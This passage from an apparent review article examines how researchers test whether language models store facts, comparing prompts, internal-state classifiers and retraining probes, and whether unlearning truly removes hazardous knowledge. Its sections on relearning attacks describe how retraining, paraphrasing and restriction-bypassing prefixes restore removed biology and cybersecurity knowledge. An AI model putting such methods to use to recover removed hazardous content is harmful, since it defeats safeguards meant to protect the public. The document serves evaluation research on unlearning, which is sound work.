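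Wu and colleagues' seven-point lead on the 100-option test suggests that their examples do more than indicate the type of answer. The examples might elicit stored facts, or they might reveal which answers are common. Splitting the data as Qin and Eisner did, so that the examples and the test share no answers, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Clarifying the question or supplying the answer

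Each of these aids can make a model recall more, but they differ in what they add to the question:

| Aid | What it adds | How it could produce an unstored fact |
|---|---|---|
| Filler or an instruction to reason | No facts | More computation may improve a guess |
| Facts the model recalls itself | No outside facts, unless someone checks or selects them | The model may infer the answer from them |
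| A list of examples | The relation, the type of answer and some common answers | The model may copy a common answer or a pattern in the names |
| The text before the answer | Other facts about the subject | The text may narrow the possible answers |
| Multiple-choice options | The answer, among wrong ones | The model may eliminate the wrong ones |

Filler and a general instruction to reason come closest to pure elicitation. The original text and the examples clarify the question, but they can also supply part of the answer. How much they supply depends on the fact. A paragraph about a band narrows down its bassist's nationality much more than it narrows down his name, and a list of birthplaces helps more with someone born in London than with someone born in Ulm. The case that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store more than they recall is therefore strongest for distinctive answers that the context doesn't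 suggest, and weakest when only a few answers are likely.

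## Whether classifiers on internal states find knowledge or learn it

A classifier trained on a model's internal states may detect facts that the model fails to express, or, like an optimized prompt, it may have learned the answers from its training examples. *Inside-Out*, an earlier paper led by Gekhman, makes the most detailed case that the facts are already in the model.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

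Gekhman's team did not judge a model by a single answer, because that answer can change with the wording of the question or the method of choosing each token. They collected many plausible answers, used some method to score each one, and counted how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one:

ranking accuracy = correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all correct–wrong pairs

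Suppose there are five candidates for Dante's birthplace. Two are correct, since Firenze is the Italian name for Florence, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravenna | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Florence | Yes | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Rome | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Firenze | Yes | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Venice | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

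The model's own probabilities rank Florence above Rome and Venice, and Firenze above only Venice, so the ranking accuracy is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The classifier ranks every pair correctly except Firenze and Ravenna, so its ranking accuracy is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. A fact counts as fully known under a given method only if its ranking accuracy is 1.

Random scores would give an average ranking accuracy of 0.5, so ranking accuracy is not the share of facts that a model stores. It also depends on the scoring method. For example, a model may rarely write "Firenze" because English texts seldom use that name, even if the model stores where Dante was born.

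*Inside-Out* defines a model as having hidden knowledge when at least one method that uses its internal states ranks answers better than every method that uses only its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman's team tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions ask who someone married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a work. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers from the model in proportion to their probability. For 64 percent of the questions, the recorded answer was not among them, so the team added it. Another model then marked every answer for correctness. After checking 1,080 of these marks by hand, the team estimated that more than 99 percent were right.

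The comparison included three methods based on the model's outputs. One uses the probability that the model writes the answer, and another adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), shows the model the question with a proposed answer and uses the probability that the model calls the answer correct.

The internal method is a linear classifier that reads the model's state after the question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, 500 per relation, each with one right and one wrong answer. They chose only questions that the model had answered correctly, because they feared the classifier might otherwise learn to detect whether the model knew an answer instead of which answer was right.

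The classifier had the highest ranking accuracy for every model and relation. It beat the best output-based method by 40 percent on average, but the gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. These differences are relative, so a 40 percent gap could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9 percent of all questions, the model never produced the recorded answer but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. The figure was 7.2 percent when counting only questions where the model also never produced the right answer in other words and gave the recorded answer a probability below 1 percent.

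Luck can explain few of these cases. The published counts imply that questions about spouses have more than 200 wrong candidates on average. With 200, a random ranking would put the right answer first about once in 200 tries.

In one published example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never produced the recorded answer, "Volvo Buses". Two correct and four wrong candidates formed eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) did so in five, and the classifier did so in all eight.

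The classifier's success here is less decisive than its perfect ranking suggests. Its highest score was only 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so it would have rejected every candidate at a cutoff of 0.5. The other correct answer, "Volvo", scored 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065. The question also contains the word "Volvo", which could have helped the classifier favour both correct answers.

### A difference between two estimates

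Gekhman's team argue that one successful internal method is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, even if better ones are possible. They are right that a better internal method could only widen the gap between internal and output-based results. However, the definition of hidden knowledge requires a comparison with all output-based methods, and a better one than those tested could close the gap.

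Suppose the classifier's ranking accuracy is 0.70 and the best of the three output-based methods gets 0.50, a measured gap of 0.20. If the best possible classifier would get 0.75 and the best possible output-based method 0.72, the true gap is only 0.03. If they would get 0.90 and 0.55, it is 0.35. The measured gap is therefore not automatically a lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues' estimate of gain has the same weakness.

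The classifier also had training that the output-based methods lacked. It learned from 4,000 labelled answers, and the researchers used about 200 further questions to choose which layer of the model it should read. A closer comparison would train a second classifier on the same questions but give it only output probabilities, including P(True) with several wordings. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a similar gap between models' choices and a classifier on their internal states, but that classifier had also learned from correct answers.

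The choice of candidate answers further disadvantages output probabilities. Most wrong candidates were answers the model had produced, whereas the recorded answer was often one it had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts, so ranking by probability will almost inevitably do badly. Gekhman's team used the model's own wrong answers because random ones would often be too easy to reject. P(True), their best output-based method, is less directly affected.

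They also left out about 8 percent of the questions because every sampled answer was correct. They mention that they could instead have given these questions a ranking accuracy of 1. Doing so for all methods would shrink a relative gap of 40 percent between 0.50 and 0.70 to about 34 percent.

The classifier's practical advantage was fairly small when it could choose only among answers the model had produced. These are average accuracies over the three models:

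| Method of choosing an answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2 |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3 |
| Classifier's favourite among the sampled answers | 23.7 |
| Classifier's favourite after adding the recorded answer | 32.0 |

The gain over the most probable answer was 1.4 points. The much larger gain in the last row depends on someone supplying the right answer as a candidate.

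### When outputs already contain the answer

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most supposed hidden knowledge is already in the model's output probabilities. They asked versions of Qwen3 whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of them did. The smallest model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

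Although the model always favoured "YES", a classifier on its internal states could still separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. So could the model's YES–NO margin, the difference between the scores it gives to those two words before it answers. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, so raising the cutoff for counting an answer as "YES" increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without a classifier.

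The table compares the two using AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one:

| Qwen3 model | YES–NO margin | Classifier on internal states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 |

A badly placed cutoff cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because ranking accuracy does not use one. *Inside-Out* computes P(True) from only two possible replies, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so this measure ranks answers almost exactly as the difference between the two letters' scores would. That is close to the baseline Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the classifier still ranked answers better.

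Two details may have lowered P(True)'s score in *Inside-Out*. A tie counts as a miss, and in the Volvo example "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980. The model also had to answer with letters, and words might have worked better. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the four-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. P(True) did not fail this badly in *Inside-Out*, where it beat the other output-based methods in every comparison.

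The logic problems differ from factual questions because the prompt contains everything needed to judge the conclusion. The results show how well an untrained output can match a classifier, but not how much of the gap on factual questions would disappear with better output-based methods.

### What the classifier could have learned

Gekhman's team removed test questions from the training data. For relations such as marriage, where the same fact can appear in either direction, they also made sure that no subject in one set was an answer in the other. The classifier therefore could not memorize the test facts, but it could still learn patterns that help with them.

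*Inside-Out* uses relations with many possible answers because a model can guess a capital more easily than a spouse. But it also classes manufacturers as hard to guess, even though a Naive Bayes classifier could predict most manufacturers in LAMA from the products' names. It leaves out questions that contain the full recorded answer, but the Volvo question stayed in because its recorded answer was "Volvo Buses".

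The correct and wrong training answers may also have differed in form. Every correct answer exactly matched the recorded name. The wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so they may have included more oddly written names. A classifier that learned to prefer names in the recorded form would have an advantage when the researchers added the recorded answer to the test candidates.

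The correct answers used in training were also the ones the model normally gave, so the classifier might have learned to favour any answer to which the model assigned high probability. That can't explain why the classifier ranked some answers first even though the model had never produced them. A preference for neatly written names could explain some of those cases, but it is a much weaker explanation when the wrong candidates were real names in the same form.

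Halving the training set to 1,000 questions made little difference, which suggests that the classifier had enough training and did not need to learn many separate facts. It could also have learned a simple rule about the form of answers from 1,000 examples.

When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions, a program that used ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as classifiers on internal states did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a program can spot without checking the logic. Short factual answers offer fewer such clues, but *Inside-Out* does not include a comparable test that uses only the text of the candidate answer.

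They also removed the premises and tested the classifier on the conclusion alone. Its AUC on the smallest model fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above chance, because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. In a second task, they made every wrong answer the right answer to a different problem. A classifier given only the answer then scored exactly 0.500.

The same design would suit factual questions. If the question were who someone married, a researcher could use other people's spouses as the wrong answers, so that right and wrong answers came from the same list of names. This would control for the form of the answer more directly than testing selectivity on random labels. The classifier could still use a shared surname or matching nationality, so a second control would need to give it the names without the model's stored facts.

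### Predicting whether a model is right

Many classifiers have the easier task of predicting whether a model's answer to a question will be correct. They can succeed by recognizing hard questions. For example, if a test mixes easy old facts with events after the model's training ended, a classifier may only be detecting recent dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares these classifiers with a program that is given only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject and length.

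Another control uses the internal states of a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict whether three models of seven to nine billion parameters would answer questions correctly. The classifiers used internal states from the question but not the answer. For two of the three models, a classifier that used another model's states did about as well on factual questions as one that used the model's own.

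The models' results matched on about 80 percent of factual questions, so whether one model could answer a question helped predict whether another could. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same classifiers only on questions where the models differed, each model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 percent. They found no advantage in mathematics. Their results suggest that internal states contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but that much of a classifier's success comes from how hard the question is.

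Question difficulty cannot produce the gap in *Inside-Out*, because each ranking compares candidate answers to the same question. The gap is therefore stronger evidence than a high score for predicting correctness. Gekhman's team similarly point out that a classifier may detect uncertainty, and that a model can be uncertain about a wrong answer without storing the right one.

Whether a classifier finds knowledge or learns it also matters for interpreting *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The researchers tested facts about names that appeared only once in that data. The seven-billion-parameter model chose the right option for 54 percent of the questions, while a linear classifier scored 84 percent at separating correct from incorrect answers. They concluded that the model stores rare facts it cannot retrieve.

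A classifier could score 84 percent by detecting when the model was unsure, even if the model stored only the facts it answered correctly. The 30-point difference therefore doesn't measure how many facts the model stores but answers incorrectly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are not directly comparable and rely instead on how each one ranks across conditions. But rare facts can be harder to answer without making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, so the rankings don't establish whether the model stores facts it answers incorrectly.

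Their comparison with events after the models' release is a more useful control. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 80 to 83 percent on facts from the training data and 61 to 64 percent on later events. For the largest model, it scored 71 to 78 percent on facts from the training data and about 51 percent on later events. The classifier evidently works better where the model has relevant training data. However, the researchers excluded any later event that one of the models got right even once in 11 open-ended attempts, which may have made the remaining events unusually hard.

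Other studies suggest why high scores for predicting correctness can mislead. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found one signal of truthfulness that depends on information passing from the question to the answer and another that comes from patterns within the answer. Models relied more on the second when they lacked the relevant knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that wrong answers based on misleading associations produce internal states similar to those for correct recall. A classifier might therefore accept a false answer that the model has learned to associate strongly with the subject.

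### Classifiers on new kinds of facts

*Inside-Out* trains and tests its classifier on the same four relations. Training a separate classifier for each relation led to similar conclusions, but the paper reports no test on a relation missing from the training data. The classifier could not have learned in training which answers were common for such a relation, so success on it would be better evidence that the classifier was drawing on knowledge in the model.

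Broader work on truth classifiers gives mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that these classifiers transfer poorly between tasks and rely on different features of the internal states for different tasks. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes similar failures in earlier work and criticizes most studies for using artificial statements instead of claims the models had produced.

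*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results from Llama 3.3 70B. Classifiers trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, but a classifier trained on every kind of data worked on every kind. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that classifiers on a model's internal states transferred to new sets of questions better than a more complex classifier on text representations from outside the model, though the internal-state classifiers stayed close to chance on school mathematics problems.

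Whether a classifier transfers can depend on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), classifiers trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer on. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they mislabeled nearly every statement containing "not". Classifiers on the middle layers did well on both kinds. A high score on held-out facts of the same form therefore does not show that a classifier has found a general signal of truth.

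A classifier may transfer poorly to a new relation even if it finds knowledge the model already has, because a model may represent different kinds of facts in different ways. Good transfer is also inconclusive, since a preference for well-written names could transfer as easily as a signal of stored facts. The most convincing test would combine a new relation with wrong answers drawn from the same list as the right ones.

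### Recognizing an answer without producing it

The classifier in *Inside-Out* scores answers it is given, so it tests recognition, while an ordinary question tests production. P(True) also tests recognition but uses only the model's output. It beat both methods based on the probability of writing an answer, so some of the difference between recognition and production is visible without internal states. P(True) may also have ranked first some of the 9 percent of answers that the classifier ranked first but the model never wrote.

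Recognizing a name can require much less information than producing it. Picking one answer from 200 equally likely candidates takes about 7.6 bits, whereas picking one person from the world's 8.2 billion takes about 33. Someone who knows only a writer's nationality, century and social circle could often pick the right spouse from a short list without being able to name them. But most of the wrong candidates came from the model, so many probably fit that general information too. Ranking the right spouse first is good evidence that the model has information about the subject, but it may not have enough to produce the name.

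*The Future of Facts* provides evidence of this gap without a trained classifier. The study trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, using ten sentences about each. The models then had to state the answer, accept it when it was proposed, and reject a wrong one. They could recognize answers before they could produce them, sometimes while they could still produce almost none.

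Further training on unrelated facts sharply reduced the models' ability to state the invented facts, but reduced their ability to recognize them much less. The models must have learned these facts during the experiment, so failing to state one did not mean that a model had lost all trace of it. Familiarity with the correct names could explain part of the result if the wrong answers were names that the models had never seen.

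After training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer instead of the old one, but they accepted both when asked whether each was correct. The recognition test therefore overestimated what they had learned about the current answer, because they had stored an association with each name without learning that one had replaced the other.

The researchers found a similar gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models were poor at both recognizing and stating facts with little coverage, good at both for facts with a lot, and better at recognizing than stating facts in between. Part of that advantage may come from knowing roughly what a stock index was worth in a given year, which is enough to reject some wrong prices but not to state the right one.

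## Whether a low score can show that knowledge is absent

A developer may want to claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. A low probe score can't support this claim if the score is only a lower bound, because a score of 5 percent is a valid lower bound whether the model stores 5 percent of the facts or all of them.

An upper limit requires knowing r, the chance that the probe gets a stored fact right. Stored facts contribute Kr to the score, so Kr can't be more than S:

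K ≤ S ÷ r

If r, the share of stored facts that the probe gets right, is at least 80 percent, a score of 5 percent means that the model stores at most 6.25 percent of the facts. If r could be as low as 10 percent, the model might store half of them. The researcher can ignore g, because correct guesses make the limit looser but not wrong. Assuming too high a value for r, however, makes the limit too low. Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuned model answered 9.7 percent of the questions about invented people correctly. A researcher who assumed that r was 90 percent would have concluded that the model stored at most 11 percent of the facts, although it had memorized nearly every biography.

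Failure on a stronger probe is better evidence that the model lacks a fact, provided that the probe has succeeded on facts the model certainly stores. Those facts must also be at least as hard to elicit as the one in question.

### Unlearning and weak tests

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, without pretraining it again. Checking whether it worked requires testing whether that knowledge is absent.

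Ordinary questions are a poor test of whether knowledge is absent. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), some models appeared never to have learned the removed facts when the questions used the wording from unlearning. With new wording, the same models gave the facts a higher probability than a model that had never learned them, by an average of 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports four methods that failed to restore forgotten knowledge in one model: storing the weights less precisely, paraphrasing the questions, adding a prefix meant to bypass restrictions, and giving five examples of the removed facts. The paper concludes only that such methods could not access the information.

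Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stronger test. They count information as removed only if the weights after unlearning are statistically independent of the answer, meaning that the mutual information between the two is zero. For example, nothing in the weights should indicate whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

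To test this, they split a set of facts at random into two parts, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. They then retrain the model on T and test it on V. If the unlearning taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, retraining on T should also make it stop withholding the facts in V. If T and V are independent, retraining on T can't teach the model the answers in V.

### Keeping the two sets independent

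Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V each time:

| Facts | How they limited the overlap between T and V |
|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Used separate events, whose dates reveal little about one another |
| MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge | Took T and V from different groups of subjects |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity | Removed skill-based questions and near-duplicates, keeping 785 of 3,260 |
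| Birth years of invented people | Generated names and years at random |

As a control, they also took a model that had never seen any of the invented birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. Reporting the best result from several learning rates and training lengths could account for much of the difference.

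A mistake in an earlier version shows how easily independence can fail. The list of invented people contained a few duplicate names with different birth years, and retraining appeared to recover the removed information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods. It is unclear how the duplicates had raised the score, since neither entry in a pair contained the other's birth year.

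### What retraining recovered

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. Gradient Difference (GD) trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, RMU disrupts its internal states when it reads such text, and the last trains it on random incorrect answers. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger measured the result with a ratio:

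recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5 percent. Deeb and Roger concluded that the methods had hidden most of the information instead of removing it.

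The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 80 percent and the unlearned model scores 70.4 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, and measured from that baseline, the unlearned model recovers 45.4 of 55 points, or about 83 percent. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, but without it, a model whose knowledge had been completely removed would still have a recovery rate of 31 percent in this example.

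This matters more for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but GD and training on wrong answers had rates below 35 percent. If the original model knew almost every birthday, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25 percent, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of that knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to erase. They warn that tests on such knowledge can make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

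### A test on facts known to be hidden

Low recovery is evidence of removal only if retraining can recover hidden facts. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, until it scored 98 percent. They then kept the first half fixed and applied unlearning to the second, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. They also trained the model to keep giving other invented people's birthdays, which should have led it to hide facts person by person.

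Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent. The probe therefore has a high r for this kind of hiding. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the probe could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, and that natural cases may differ from their artificial one.

The same question arises with methods built to withstand retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on the cybersecurity questions with Llama 3.1 8B:

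| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy on V after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking, which alters the output of some layers | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with two additions | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Both additions steer unlearning away from the directions in which the model's internal states vary most. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes those directions, and retraining quickly changes them back. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much of the change retraining reverses in each direction:

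share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance in that direction × number of retraining steps)

Here c is a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps.

The score of 31.6 percent is close to guessing, so the new method may have removed most of the facts. But it may also have lowered r by hiding the facts where retraining has little effect. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining could not reliably rebuild the low-variance directions. That would explain why this probe fails, but another might still succeed. Applying the new method to Deeb and Roger's model with the fixed layers, which certainly still contains the birthdays, would be a useful check.

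### When the test teaches the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite concern, that a test can put new information into the model, which is then mistaken for a failure of unlearning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which is older than the test material and could not have known the answers, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, which they attribute to misleading patterns in the questions. The set has ten questions about each of 200 authors, so some of the gain may also have come from learning about the same authors, unless the training and held-out questions covered different ones.

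The answer format can also change whether a model appears to know something. With an optimized prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent on hazardous biology when it had to choose a lettered option and 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer. Anyone who relied only on written answers to conclude that knowledge is absent would miss whatever the model can still recognize.

Deeb and Roger's control largely resolves the concern that retraining might teach the model the invented birthdays, but they report no such control for the facts from pretraining. Such a control would require a similar model that had never learned those facts. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses models of this kind, trained on data without the unwanted material, as its baseline for retraining.

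Other results are hard to explain as the model learning the removed facts from the retraining data. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU had lowered accuracy on hazardous biology to 29.9 percent. Retraining on five examples from outside the removed material raised it to 62.4 percent, close to the original 64.4. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on a tenth of the removed facts raised accuracy on the others from zero to above 60 percent in the most extreme case. The other facts were separate from the retrained ones but not shown to be independent of them. Retraining on 1,000 general instructions with no evident connection to the removed facts also restored some of the knowledge in most of the models.

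In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) check tests of knowledge on 30 models trained with a set of facts and 30 trained on similar material without them. A standard measure of word overlap with the right answer had an AUC of 0.79, so a random model with the facts would score below a random model without them about a fifth of the time. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 measures in this way, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compares 13 on a model that also processes images. Such comparisons expose tests that miss stored facts and tests that reward guessing. However, a test that works on facts from fine-tuning may do worse on facts from pretraining.

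### Facts labelled unknown

Researchers also claim that knowledge is absent when they sort facts by whether a model knows them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten prompts, each containing four random examples. For every prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, and 3,462 of 10,481 test questions fell into this category.

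They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 other questions and tested it again. In the table, "highly known" facts are those the model had originally got right with its most probable answer to every prompt. "Weakly known" facts are those it had got right only in sampled answers. The first three columns of results are from the point where overall accuracy peaked:

| Questions used for fine-tuning | Highly known (%) | Weakly known (%) | Unknown (%) | Unknown, after much longer training (%) |
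|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weakly known | 95.0 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Natural mixture | 98.0 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The model never correctly answered more than 3.2 percent of the questions about facts labelled unknown, or about 110 questions. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a strong indicator that the model really didn't know most of these facts. The label's reliability also depended on the number of prompts. After fine-tuning, the model was more accurate on facts that had been labelled unknown after fewer than ten prompts.

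But the fine-tuned model also got most of the weakly known facts wrong, even though the model had already answered each of them correctly at least once. With the natural mixture, if r is taken from the highly known facts, at most 1.8 ÷ 98.0, or about 2 percent, of the unknown facts are stored. If r is taken from the weakly known facts, the limit is 1.8 ÷ 14.1, or about 13 percent. The higher limit seems more appropriate, since a stored fact that the model gets wrong 170 times is probably hard to recall. Even that limit is too low if such facts are harder to bring out than weakly known ones. However, some of the correct answers on weakly known facts may have been lucky guesses, so r for hard but stored facts is uncertain.

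Both the label and the later test also required an exact match with the recorded answer. In a sample of 100 answers marked wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer and four were either more specific or less specific than it. A model that always uses a different name for the right answer would fail before and after fine-tuning, so the agreement between the two tests would not show whether it stores the answer.

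Gekhman et al. and Calderon et al. later found that reasoning can bring out further answers in newer models, so "unknown" is better read as "not found by this procedure".

### Which error costs more

A probe can be good at supporting one claim and poor at supporting the other. For a single fact, a failure is (1 − g) ÷ (1 − r) times as likely if the model doesn't store the fact as if it does. A correct answer is r ÷ g times as likely if the model stores it as if it doesn't. Two hypothetical probes show the difference:

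| Probe | r | g | Evidence for absence from a failure | Evidence for storage from a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.4 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| Heavy retraining | 0.95 | 0.30 | 14 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |

Retraining is much better than the cautious prompt for showing that a fact is gone, even though the model learns many answers from it. The cautious prompt misses most of what the model stores, but when the aim is to show that a fact is there, it is much better than retraining.

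When a probe supplies facts itself, a developer checking whether unlearning worked can wrongly conclude that it failed, and a researcher looking for hidden knowledge can attribute those facts to the model. When a probe misses facts the model knows, the researcher only underestimates the model's knowledge, but the developer can wrongly conclude that the knowledge is absent.

For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, false reassurance is usually the worse mistake, because the developer may release a model that still contains them. It then makes sense to use the strongest available probe and accept some false alarms. But if every model fails the test, developers can't use it to find out which unlearning methods work. A researcher who claims that a model knows more than its answers reveal needs a low g instead, even if the probe misses many stored facts.
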